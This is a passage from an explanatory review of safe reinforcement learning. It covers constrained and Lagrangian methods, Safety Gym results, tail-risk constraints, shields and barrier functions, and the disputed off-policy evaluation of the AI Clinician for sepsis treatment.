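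In those experiments, CPO kept the cost near the limit throughout training, while a Lagrangian method with the same trust region often exceeded the limit or overcorrected. With the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian method roughly met the limit until about iteration 350. The robot then learned to run, and its cost rose too quickly for the method to adjust the Lagrange multiplier in time. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in two simpler tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

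### Safety Gym

Two years later, a larger test reversed this ranking. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot has to do a task without touching hazards. The three robots are Point, which moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box) at two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 environments. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot can't memorize a safe route.

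An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact has a cost of 1. The limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. The researchers trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs per environment. The table shows averages over all 18 environments, relative to PPO without a constraint. "Excess cost" is how much the final policy's average cost exceeds the limit.

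| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with Lagrangian price | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian price | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO earned more reward than the Lagrangian methods but exceeded the limit in nearly every environment. Ray and colleagues attribute this to CPO's approximation errors and infer that these environments are harder than the ones in the 2017 paper. They also left out the learned predictor that had given CPO its safety margin, which puts it at somewhat of a disadvantage in the comparison. The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but performed much worse. With Doggo, they scored only 0.00 and 0.05 on return, although unconstrained PPO had learned to walk. Because the robot couldn't walk under the Lagrangian methods, its staying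 away from hazards doesn't show that they solved the problem.

The last column of the table measures safety during training, which a final score leaves out. The limit of 25 per episode corresponds to an average cost of 0.025 per step over all of training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many later benchmarks compare only the final policies. Even the average over training can hide large swings, so the *Case Study* for OmniSafe, a library of safe-learning algorithms, also looks at the largest violation and how often the cost stays below the limit.

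### Results from 2025 and 2026

Safety Gym has several successors, including *GUARD* (2023) and Safety-Gymnasium, which most recent comparisons use. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues did 2,480 training runs on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks for *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For each task and each of two cost limits, they compared the standard Lagrange multiplier update, a PID update without the derivative term, and the best of 25 fixed multipliers.

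No method was consistently best. Over the 16 combinations of task and limit, the average final cost exceeded the limit in four cases with the standard update and in seven with each of the others. The standard update exceeded the limit only slightly, with an average cost of at most 27.8 against a limit of 25. The PID version's average cost on one navigation task was 27.5 against a limit of 10, but its proportional coefficient was only 0.0001. Stooke and colleagues used 0.25 or 1 in their main tests, so these results are little evidence of how stronger damping would perform.

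Results also varied widely between runs with the same settings. On one task with a harm limit of 400, the best fixed penalty weight gave an average harm of 284 with a standard deviation of 428. Spoor and colleagues suggest that practitioners may need to train with a stricter limit than the one they want to meet.

These methods learn only from fresh data. Off-policy methods reuse old records, so they need fewer steps, but they rely on a neural network called the cost critic to estimate the current policy's cost. If the critic estimates 20 when the true cost is 30 and the limit is 25, the penalty on cost falls even though the policy is breaking the limit. Training also favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates, just as the hospital choosing among twenty policies favoured those whose value was overestimated.

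In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) try to make off-policy training more stable. For each recorded state in a training batch, their method tests 15 or 63 small random changes to the policy's action. If the critic predicts that one of them would reduce a violation enough to justify the change, training pulls the policy towards it. This pull has its own weight, which doesn't fall when the policy becomes safe, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy exceeds the limit again. The method also corrects the critic by the difference between its average estimate and the average cost in recent episodes. They call this a heuristic because the two averages cover different states.

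They tested it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25, using five training runs per task and 100 test episodes per run. SAC and TD3 are standard off-policy algorithms, CVPO is an off-policy method that uses a trust region, and CPO and CUP learn only from fresh data.

| Method | Tasks with average cost above 25 | Highest average cost on any task |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with Lagrangian price | 4 of 8 | 195.3 |
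| TD3 with Lagrangian price | 3 of 8 | 72.9 |
| SAC with PID price | 3 of 8 | 34.1 |
| TD3 with PID price | 2 of 8 | 32.4 |
| CVPO | 1 of 8 | 25.1 |
| CPO | 6 of 8 | 61.1 |
| CUP | 2 of 8 | 119.4 |
| SAC with SGPC | 0 of 8 | 14.4 |
| TD3 with SGPC | 0 of 8 | 15.6 |

Training lasted only 1 to 3 million steps, which puts CPO and CUP at a disadvantage. SGPC had low costs but earned somewhat lower rewards than the best competitor on all three navigation tasks. On the task with a four-legged robot, however, SAC with SGPC earned the highest reward of any method.

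Even with SGPC, some episodes violated the constraint, which the average cost does not show. On a navigation task with the Car robot, SAC with SGPC had an average cost of 13.0 and a standard deviation of 18.5. If every episode's cost had been between 0 and 25, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 12.5, so some episodes must have gone over 25.

### What an average limit permits

A policy with a cost of 0 in 95% of runs and 500 in the other 5% has an average cost of 25, which exactly meets the Safety Gym limit. In each run with a cost of 500, the robot spends half of its 1,000 steps in contact with hazards.

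One way to prevent this is to constrain the tail of the cost distribution. A chance constraint limits the probability that a run's total cost $C$ exceeds a threshold. Limiting the probability of a cost above 25 to 1% would rule out this policy, whose probability is 5%. Another option is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{x}\left\{x + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C - x)\big]\right\}.$$

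For this policy, the CVaR is 500 for the worst 5% of runs and 250 for the worst 10%. Unlike a chance constraint, CVaR depends on how bad the bad runs are.

*Saute RL* (2022) shows how much the choice of constraint can matter. The table gives the costs of several methods during training on a task where a Car robot must reach a goal. Sauté adds the remaining cost allowance to the state, so the policy can become more careful as the allowance runs out.

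| Method | Average cost | 90% of runs cost at most | 99% of runs cost at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian price | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| TRPO with PID price | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR constraint | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The PID method reduced the average cost by almost a third, but its 99th-percentile cost was higher than with no constraint. The CVaR constraint greatly reduced both, although 1% of runs still had a cost of 39 or more. All the methods scored similarly on the task itself.

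Tail constraints need more data because only the worst episodes provide information about the tail. An update for the Point or Car robot in Safety Gym used 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, so the worst 5% is one or two episodes. If costs in the tail vary as much as costs overall, estimating the average of the worst 5% takes about 20 times as many episodes as estimating the overall average with the same precision. For the policy that has a cost of 500 in 5% of episodes, 21% of 30-episode batches would contain no bad episode. If only 0.1% of episodes were bad, it would take about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

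### Avoiding violations from the start

A program that knows nothing about an environment can learn that an action is unsafe only by taking it. Any guarantee that covers the whole of training therefore depends on prior knowledge, usually a policy already known to be safe.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy from a simulator or old records, which they assume meets the cost limit under every model of the environment that prior knowledge allows. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy act only while

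$$\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t\, \bar Q_C(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

The sum is the cost so far in the episode. $\bar Q_C$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. It includes a penalty for uncertainty in a learned model of the environment. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over, much as a shield replaces an unsafe action. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the new policy can act more often.

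Wendl and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the model's error estimates are valid and that the environment is smooth, with known limits on how quickly its behaviour can change. It also assumes that the cautious policy's cost is no higher than the best constrained policy's from every state, which would be hard to verify outside a simulator.

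In practice, SOOPER uses a group of neural networks and treats their disagreement as the model's uncertainty, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. It still kept the measured cost within the limit throughout training in every simulated test. On a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward without breaking the limit in any of five runs.

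### The average policy and the last one

Many proofs for Lagrangian methods cover the average of all the policies produced during training, but people usually deploy the last one. Suppose policy A has a return of 10 and causes 50 units of harm, while policy B has no return and causes no harm. If average harm is limited to 25, the best choice is to use each in half of all runs, for an average return of 5. With a Lagrange multiplier of 0.19, A scores higher, since 10 − 0.19 × 50 = 0.5 and B scores 0. At 0.21, B scores higher. At exactly 0.20, every split between them scores the same, so maximising the score doesn't identify the even split.

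A Lagrangian method can therefore keep switching between A and B. The average cost over training may approach 25 even though each policy's cost is either 0 or 50. Picking one of the training policies at random for each run would preserve the guarantee on the average cost, but the last policy, if deployed alone, might be A.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for the last policy by adding two terms, both of strength $\tau$, to the Lagrangian objective. One rewards randomness in the policy, so the mix of actions changes gradually with the Lagrange multiplier instead of abruptly. The other pulls the multiplier towards zero, which dampens its swings but introduces a small error. With a single constraint, the multiplier settles when the cost exceeds the limit by $\tau$ times the multiplier,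 so accurate results require a small $\tau$.

Their proof assumes the Slater condition, which requires some policy to stay under the limit by a margin $\xi$. If no policy can earn more than $H$ in total reward, the correct penalty per unit of harm (the Lagrange multiplier) can't exceed $H/\xi$, because at any higher penalty the safe policy's lower harm would outweigh all the reward another policy could earn. The safe policy has to exist, but the program doesn't need to start with it, so the theorem allows violations during learning.

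Such guarantees still require a very large number of episodes. For problems with a finite number of states, Tran and colleagues reduced the bound on the episodes needed for the last policy to be within $\epsilon$ of the target from roughly $\epsilon^{-14}$ to $\epsilon^{-6}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error now multiplies the bound by 64, rather than by about 16,000.

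## Blocking unsafe actions before they are taken (from 2018)

A policy trained under a limit on average cost can still take a disastrous action in a single run. Another approach adds a filter that checks each action before the policy takes it and replaces any that could lead to harm, so even a badly trained policy can run safely. The strictest filters protect every run, not just the average, but they require the designer to know much more in advance.

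### States that are safe now but already doomed

A filter that rejects only actions with immediately harmful results acts too late. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. At 20 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², this is 40 m. If a wall is 30 m ahead, the car has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, define two sets of states to make this distinction. The safe set contains the states that break no rule at present, and a policy's feasible set contains the states from which the policy will never break one. The car 30 m from the wall is in the safe set but not in any policy's feasible set. A filter therefore has to keep the system in states from which some policy can avoid ever breaking a rule. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012)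 used an early form of this idea in an algorithm that explores only where it expects to be able to get back out.

The boundary between escapable and doomed states depends on the model. If the car's brakes deliver only 4 m/s² instead of the modeled 5 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. The filter would still let it travel at that speed 40 m from the wall, and it would hit the wall at about 9 m/s even under full braking.

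### Shields computed from a model and a rule

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; presented at a conference in 2018) showed how to compute such a filter automatically. The designer supplies a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and an abstraction, a coarse model with finitely many states that covers everything the environment might do. The model doesn't need to include probabilities.

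The algorithm combines the rule and the abstraction into a game. In each round, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction permits, and then the system picks an action. The system loses if the rule is ever broken. Let $F$ be the set of game states in which the rule still holds, and let $\text{next}(g,l,a)$ be the state that follows $g$ after observation $l$ and action $a$. Starting with $W_0 = F$, the algorithm repeatedly computes

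$$W_{k+1} = \{\, g \in W_k : \text{for every } l \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \text{next}(g,l,a) \in W_k \,\}.$$

Each pass removes states from which the environment could force the system out of the current set. When a pass removes nothing, the remaining set $W$ is the winning region, from which the system can always keep to the rule. The shield then allows an action only if it leads to a state in $W$.

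Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If it opened at 94 litres, 6 litres could flow in before it could close, so the shield blocks opening above 93. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until there are 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain before a closed valve could reopen. Between these limits, the learning program can look for the schedule that uses the least energy.

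A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the action the policy chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement also works with a policy that was trained without a shield. During training, the learning algorithm can either penalize the rejected action or assign it the reward earned by the substitute. In both cases the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

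If the abstraction covers everything the real environment can do, no run ever breaks the rule, however the policy learns. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only when some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation. The computation needed to build a shield depends on the rule and the abstraction, so details that don't affect safety don't add to it. But each quantity that does affect safety multiplies the number of states. Ten connected tanks with 100 levels each would have $10^{20}$ combinations of levels.

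The guarantee holds only if the abstraction is correct. The shield has to work only in environments that fit the abstraction, so the game counts every state in which the environment has departed from it as a win for the system. As a result, once the real system produces an observation that the abstraction rules out, the shield stops blocking any actions. A sensible design would treat such an observation as an alarm and hand control to a simple emergency routine.

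### Barrier functions for continuous control

Shields of this kind need a finite list of states and actions, but a car's speed and braking vary continuously. Engineers can use a control barrier function instead. This is a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive in the region where the system must stay and negative outside it. The filter requires every action to satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\kappa\, h(x),$$

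where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly $h$ may fall, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. If $h$ starts at $h_0 \ge 0$, it is at least $h_0 e^{-\kappa t}$ after time $t$, so it never becomes negative.

If the policy proposes an action $u_\pi$, the filter applies the nearest action that satisfies the inequality:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_\pi\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\kappa\, h(x) \text{ and the machine's physical limits}.$$

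A proposed action that already satisfies both conditions passes unchanged. For many machines, $dh/dt$ depends linearly on the action, so this is a small quadratic program that a computer can solve many times a second.

For the car, a suitable function is $h = d - v^2/(2b)$, the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. The distance alone would not work, because its rate of change at any instant is $-v$, whatever the brakes are doing. With the stopping distance included, the inequality becomes a limit on the car's acceleration:

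$$u \le b\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right).$$

The table shows what happens at 20 m/s if the policy keeps proposing to accelerate at 1 m/s², with $b = 5$ m/s² and $\kappa = 1$ per second.

| Distance to wall | Margin $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration | Action applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | +5.0 m/s² | +1.0 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
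| 40 m | 0 m | −5.0 m/s² | −5.0 m/s² |

The designer must know how the machine responds to each action and must find a function $h$ for which some available action always satisfies the inequality. The car's function meets this condition because full braking keeps $h$ constant. If the model is exact and the filter acts continuously, a car that starts with $h \ge 0$ never hits the wall. A filter that acts ten times a second needs an extra margin because the car covers 2 m between updates. Running the filter takes little computation, even for a machine with many motors. Finding a valid $h$ for such a machine is much harder, and there is no general method for doing so.

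### Widening a safe region with a statistical model

A barrier function keeps a system inside a region. A Lyapunov function can also show that the system returns to a target state, such as a pendulum standing upright. The function $E(x)$ is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and for mechanical systems the energy is often a good candidate. If a policy lowers $E$ at every step from every state with $E(x) \le c$ other than the target, then these states form a region of attraction, meaning that a system that starts in the region never leaves it and eventually settles at the target.

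Checking that $E$ falls requires predicting the next state. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) started from an approximate model and learned the real region through experiments on the system, with a high probability of never leaving it. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues extended this approach to improve the policy as well. They note that earlier methods for finite problems, including Moldovan and Abbeel's, required an accurate probabilistic model.

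Their algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the errors of the approximate model. This statistical method gives a prediction $\mu_n(x,u)$ of the next state after $n$ measurements, along with an error estimate $\sigma_n(x,u)$ that grows with distance from the data. An action $u$ in state $x$ passes if

$$E\big(\mu_n(x,u)\big) + L_E\,\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x,u) \;<\; E(x) - L\tau.$$

The left side is the highest plausible value of $E$ after the step. The factor $\beta_n$ sets the width of the error bars, and $L_E$ limits how quickly $E$ can change between nearby states. The algorithm can check only a grid of states, so the term $L\tau$ allows for the states in between. Here $\tau$ is the largest distance to a grid point, and $L$ is another limit on rates of change.

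In each round, the algorithm updates the policy and finds the largest $c$ for which every grid state in the region passes. It then tries the action with the widest error bars among those whose worst plausible result stays inside the region. The new measurement narrows the error bars, so more states pass and the region can grow.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated region always lies inside the true one and the experiments never leave it. The designer must supply a Lyapunov function, limits on how sharply the system's behaviour can change, and a first policy that works near the target. The system must also be deterministic.

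The test used a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The starting model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region had grown and control had improved greatly, and the pendulum never fell. However, the experiment used $\beta_n = 2$ because the theoretical value was too cautious. With this setting, the error bars hold with high probability at each state separately but not at every state simultaneously, so the experiment lacks the theorem's full guarantee.

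The grid limits the method to small systems. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum needs 10,000 grid states to cover its angle and angular speed, and a six-joint robot arm would need $10^{24}$ states. Wendl and colleagues add that the method relies on someone resetting the system at every time step.

### Sampled models and cautious policies

Two 2026 methods, discussed earlier for their guarantees on expected cost, need no grid. Vignola and colleagues sample many complete models of the environment from the designer's prior knowledge. Their algorithm accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays under a slightly tightened limit in every sampled model. As data arrive, it clips each model to the current error bars. In the braking example, if the samples included braking rates of 4, 4.5 and 5 m/s², a policy would have to be safe at 4.

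The proof requires at least one sample close to the truth. If each sample has a probability $p$ of being close, a 95% chance of getting one requires $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-p)$ samples, or 299 when $p$ is 1%. In the bound from Vignola and colleagues, $p$ shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables. If it were 10% for one variable, it would be 0.001% for five, and the algorithm would need about 300,000 samples. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover so few.

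Their experiments show why one model isn't enough. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, policies that met the limit in every sampled model stayed within it throughout training, while those that met it only in the average model broke it in the actual task. On a remote-controlled race car, relying on the average prediction also led to higher penalties for collisions.

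In SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, the cautious policy could take over so often that the new policy has little to learn from. SOOPER therefore trains the new policy in a learned simulator, where a run ends at the point of takeover. The new policy is then rewarded with a low estimate of what the cautious policy would achieve from there, so it learns to avoid takeovers whenever it can safely do better. SOOPER also kept within the cost limit when it controlled a pole on a cart from 64 × 64 pixel images, a task with far too many states to represent as a grid.

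### Shields built from recorded data

A shield normally requires a model before any data exist. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build one from old records instead. The designer still has to say which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. For an action that appears $N$ times in the records, the method puts an interval around the estimated probability of each next state, with a margin of

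$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}.$$

Here $\delta_T$ is the tolerated error rate divided by the number of possible transitions. The shield assumes the worst probabilities within these intervals. It allows an action only if, under the safest continuation, the probability of reaching a target state without passing through an unsafe one is above $1-\theta$.

The intervals are wide when data are scarce. With an overall error rate of 10% and 1,000 possible transitions, 100 records of an action give a margin of 0.22. If the action could lead directly to an unsafe state but never did in those records, a shield with $\theta = 0.2$ would still block it. The shield would need at least 124 records of the action, none leading to the unsafe state, to allow it.

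With 90% confidence, every action the shield allows meets the threshold in the real environment. But the threshold applies to each decision separately, regardless of earlier risks. If an allowed action has a 10% chance of disaster and the policy takes it ten times, the chance of at least one disaster is 65%. Galesloot and colleagues accept this limitation to keep the computation manageable. If no action meets the threshold in some state, their implementation allows the actions that come closest.

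They combined the shield with baseline bootstrapping, which keeps the old policy's choices where there is little data, and ran each of four test problems 1,000 times. In the largest, a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs, whatever the amount of data. In Frozen Lake, where the program must cross a grid without falling into holes, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal. With plenty of data, shielded and unshielded policies performed about equally well. Part of the shield's advantage must come from the extra information about unsafe states and possible transitions, which the unshielded methods didn't use.

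### Certifying the policy itself

A shield can hide that a policy has forgotten how to behave safely, which becomes dangerous if anyone switches the shield off. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) instead certifies a region of policy parameters before further training. It starts with a policy that is safe on one task and a function that labels each action in each state as safe or unsafe. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step.

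The method looks for the largest box around the policy's parameters in which every policy gives its highest probability to a safe action in every state that has an unsafe one. To check this, it calculates the lowest total probability that any policy in the box could give to the safe actions. If a state has $k$ safe actions and this total is above $k/(k+1)$, the most probable action must be safe, because at least one safe action has a probability above $1/(k+1)$ and all the unsafe actions together have less than that. Any gradient method, such as PPO, can then train the policy on a new task, as long as it moves the parameters back into the box after every update.

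Anisimov and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for the old task. The table gives averages over ten training runs on a 4 × 4 Frozen Lake, where the new task had holes in different places.

| Method | Critical states with a safe choice, old task | Safe runs, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
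|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A few wrong choices had a large effect because they were in states the policy reached. In a second game, where the program collected apples and had to avoid poisoned ones, ordinary fine-tuning also erased the safe choice in some states, but every run was still safe because the policy never reached those states.

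The certificate covers only the old task, so it does not protect against the holes in the new one. The deployed policy must also always take its most probable action, and the designer must list every state in which some action is unsafe. The proof assumes that each of those states has at least one safe action. The braking car breaks this assumption, because close to the wall every action leads to a crash. The designer would first have to label these states as unsafe too, which requires knowing the stopping distance and therefore having a model of the brakes. On an 8 × 8 lake, SafeAdapt kept its perfect safety record on the old task but did slightly worse on the new one.

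### Wrong models and incomplete rules

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the environment and on a written definition of "unsafe". Robust methods rely less on exact assumptions about the environment because they plan for a range of models. If the car's braking could be anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s², planning for 4 instead of 5 adds 10 m to the required stopping distance at 20 m/s. But the range is also an assumption. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the car needs 67 m to stop, and on ice that allows 1 m/s² it needs 200 m. A filter that always allowed for ice would make the car too slow to be useful. Error bars learned from data can narrow the range, but measurements from dry roads don't show how the car brakes on ice.

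Another response is to learn the safety margin from experience, without a model of the environment. Hao and colleagues train a network to predict a risk score for each state. In the simplest version, the score is $\gamma^N$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $N$ is the number of steps until the policy first breaks a rule. The score is zero if the policy never breaks one. When a policy update that raises the reward would also raise the risk, the method removes the conflicting parts of the reward-raising and risk-lowering updates before combining them.

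They tested this on a car that had to brake for an obstacle, starting from 15 combinations of distance and speed. The learned policy avoided a collision in all 15 cases, and its cost, which included braking effort, averaged 1.05% above the best possible. Constrained policy optimization also avoided every collision, but its cost was 39.44% above the best possible. The three other methods each failed from at least one starting point.

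The learned boundary closely matched the true stopping distance over most of the range, but less closely where the car had rarely driven. This is a serious weakness because people most need a safety margin in rare situations. Distant danger is also hard to detect. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 500 steps away gives a score of only 0.007, which a small prediction error could hide. On four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the method broke a constraint in 0.3% to 4.9% of episodes late in training, compared with 4.8% to 50.2% for constrained policy optimization. A learned margin can make violations much rarer, but it does not rule them out as a correct shield would.

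Better models and margins don't help if the definition of "unsafe" is incomplete. In the braking test, the only rule was that the car must not reach the obstacle. Sudden full braking always satisfied that rule, even if it would have caused a driver behind to crash into the car. More data on the car's brakes would not reveal the missing rule, so someone has to notice the danger and write it down. Filters are therefore most useful where engineers can define harm as limits on measurable quantities, such as distance or water level. A warfarin filter could cap the dose, but nobody can list in advance every state that will lead a particular patient to bleed.

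## Hospital and court records, where assumptions fail (from 2018)

When nobody can specify in advance which treatments are safe, old records may be the only guide to a new policy. Hospital and court records are hard to use this way because they contain no action probabilities, and the people who made the decisions often knew more than they wrote down. The best-known attempt to use them concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

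### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but they disagree widely about the doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) looked for better doses in the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They then tested the resulting policy on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units.

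Forty-eight variables summarized each patient's condition every four hours, for up to 72 hours. A clustering algorithm sorted these summaries into 750 states. Each of the 25 actions combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The only reward came at the end and was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. The discount factor was 0.99 per step.

The team counted how often each action led from one state to another, dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and solved the resulting Markov decision process. They repeated this with 500 different clusterings and kept the policy with the highest 95% lower bound. They computed the bound by bootstrapping weighted importance sampling estimates, a combination that can let a harmful policy pass a safety test when the data contain few examples of its actions. In a later reply to critics, the team called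 bootstrapping "safe enough in high risk applications such as healthcare".

In the 128 test units, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI policy would have given less fluid than the doctors did, and vasopressors 30% of the time rather than 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

The estimate of 84.5 is hard to believe. Even with no discounting, it implies that about 8% of patients would die, half the recorded rate of 16.4%. With the discount that makes the doctors' 56.9 consistent with that recorded rate, it implies that almost no patients would die.

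### Twenty-five patients

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's creators, examined how much evidence supports such an estimate. They trained a similar policy, with 750 states and 25 actions, on data from the same Boston hospital. Because this policy always picks the same action in a given state, a patient's record counts toward the estimate only if the doctors chose the recommended action at every step.

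On average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients met this condition, so the effective sample size, which accounts for unequal weights, was at most 25. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of zero by evaluating a policy that follows the recommendation 99% of the time and takes one of the other 24 actions 1% of the time. This makes little practical difference. If the 1% is spread evenly, each of the other actions is about 2,400 times less likely under the policy than the recommended one, so a patient whose treatment departed from the recommendation even once usually receives almost no weight.

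The ranking of the policies also depended on the estimator. A weighted doubly robust estimator favoured the learned policy, but weighted per-decision importance sampling gave the highest value to never treating anyone. A model-based method estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, on a scale where 50 already meant that no patient would die during a stay of average length.

Gottesman and colleagues also showed that low mortality among patients whose doses matched a policy's recommendations is weak evidence for the policy. When they plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses, it was lowest where the gap was zero, but they got similar curves for a policy of random doses and for one of no treatment. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends low doses will appear to match what survivors received.

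### The dispute over rewards and missing treatment

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to a warning sign in the original results, where a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. The AI Clinician's creators replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that the estimator evaluates the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, and these patients are the healthiest. Their own policy gave more vasopressors than the doctors did, so withholding treatment could not explain its score.

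That answers one criticism, but the patients whose doctors acted as the policy recommends can still be unusual, whatever the treatment. The reply also noted that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. This is a weak safeguard over a course of treatment, because few patients would have received the recommended action at every step.

The reply's test of the model has a similar gap. Simulated patients had a mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the actual 22.5%, but the simulation followed the doctors' policy, so the match gives little evidence about what would happen under a different policy.

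Jeter and colleagues also objected to a reward based only on survival, because it ignores whether a treatment restores blood pressure. They built their own version of the model from 5,366 patients and described one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while the learned policy advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the model was different from theirs and that the example was a single, peculiar patient. They added that treatments can improve blood pressure or urine output and still worsen survival, which is a good reason not to reward those readings alone. But a reward that arrives only at the end makes evaluation harder, because it doesn't show which of a patient's many treatments helped.

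The four-hour summaries can also hide why a drug was given. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same interval, the average may look normal. The record then appears to show a doctor giving the drug to someone who did not need it.

### From retrospective scores to the bedside

Komorowski and colleagues described their system as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) reported that the successor, AI Clinician II, beat both the doctors and the original system on three off-policy estimators, but these scores were still retrospective. The paper capped each patient's weight at 10 billion, which is too high to stop a few patients from dominating the result.

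The original system has moved towards prospective testing. In a study called XP1, off-duty doctors reviewed its advice on batches of patient data. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a trial registration, describes a plan to run the system at the bedside in four London intensive-care units and enrol 64 participants. That study would measure technical reliability and whether doctors agreed with the advice, and a randomized trial of patient outcomes would come later. Another copy, last updated in February 2023, lists the status of XP2 as unknown, and the registration offers no evidence that patients do better with the system.

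*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied a different sepsis model and found that a model can score well on average yet give poor advice where doctors most need help. On 6,928 held-out patients, weighted importance sampling put the model 2.97 points above the doctors (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). For patients whose plausible treatments varied most, the model scored 1.43 points below the doctors. The interval for that figure included zero, but the drop relative to other patients was statistically significant.

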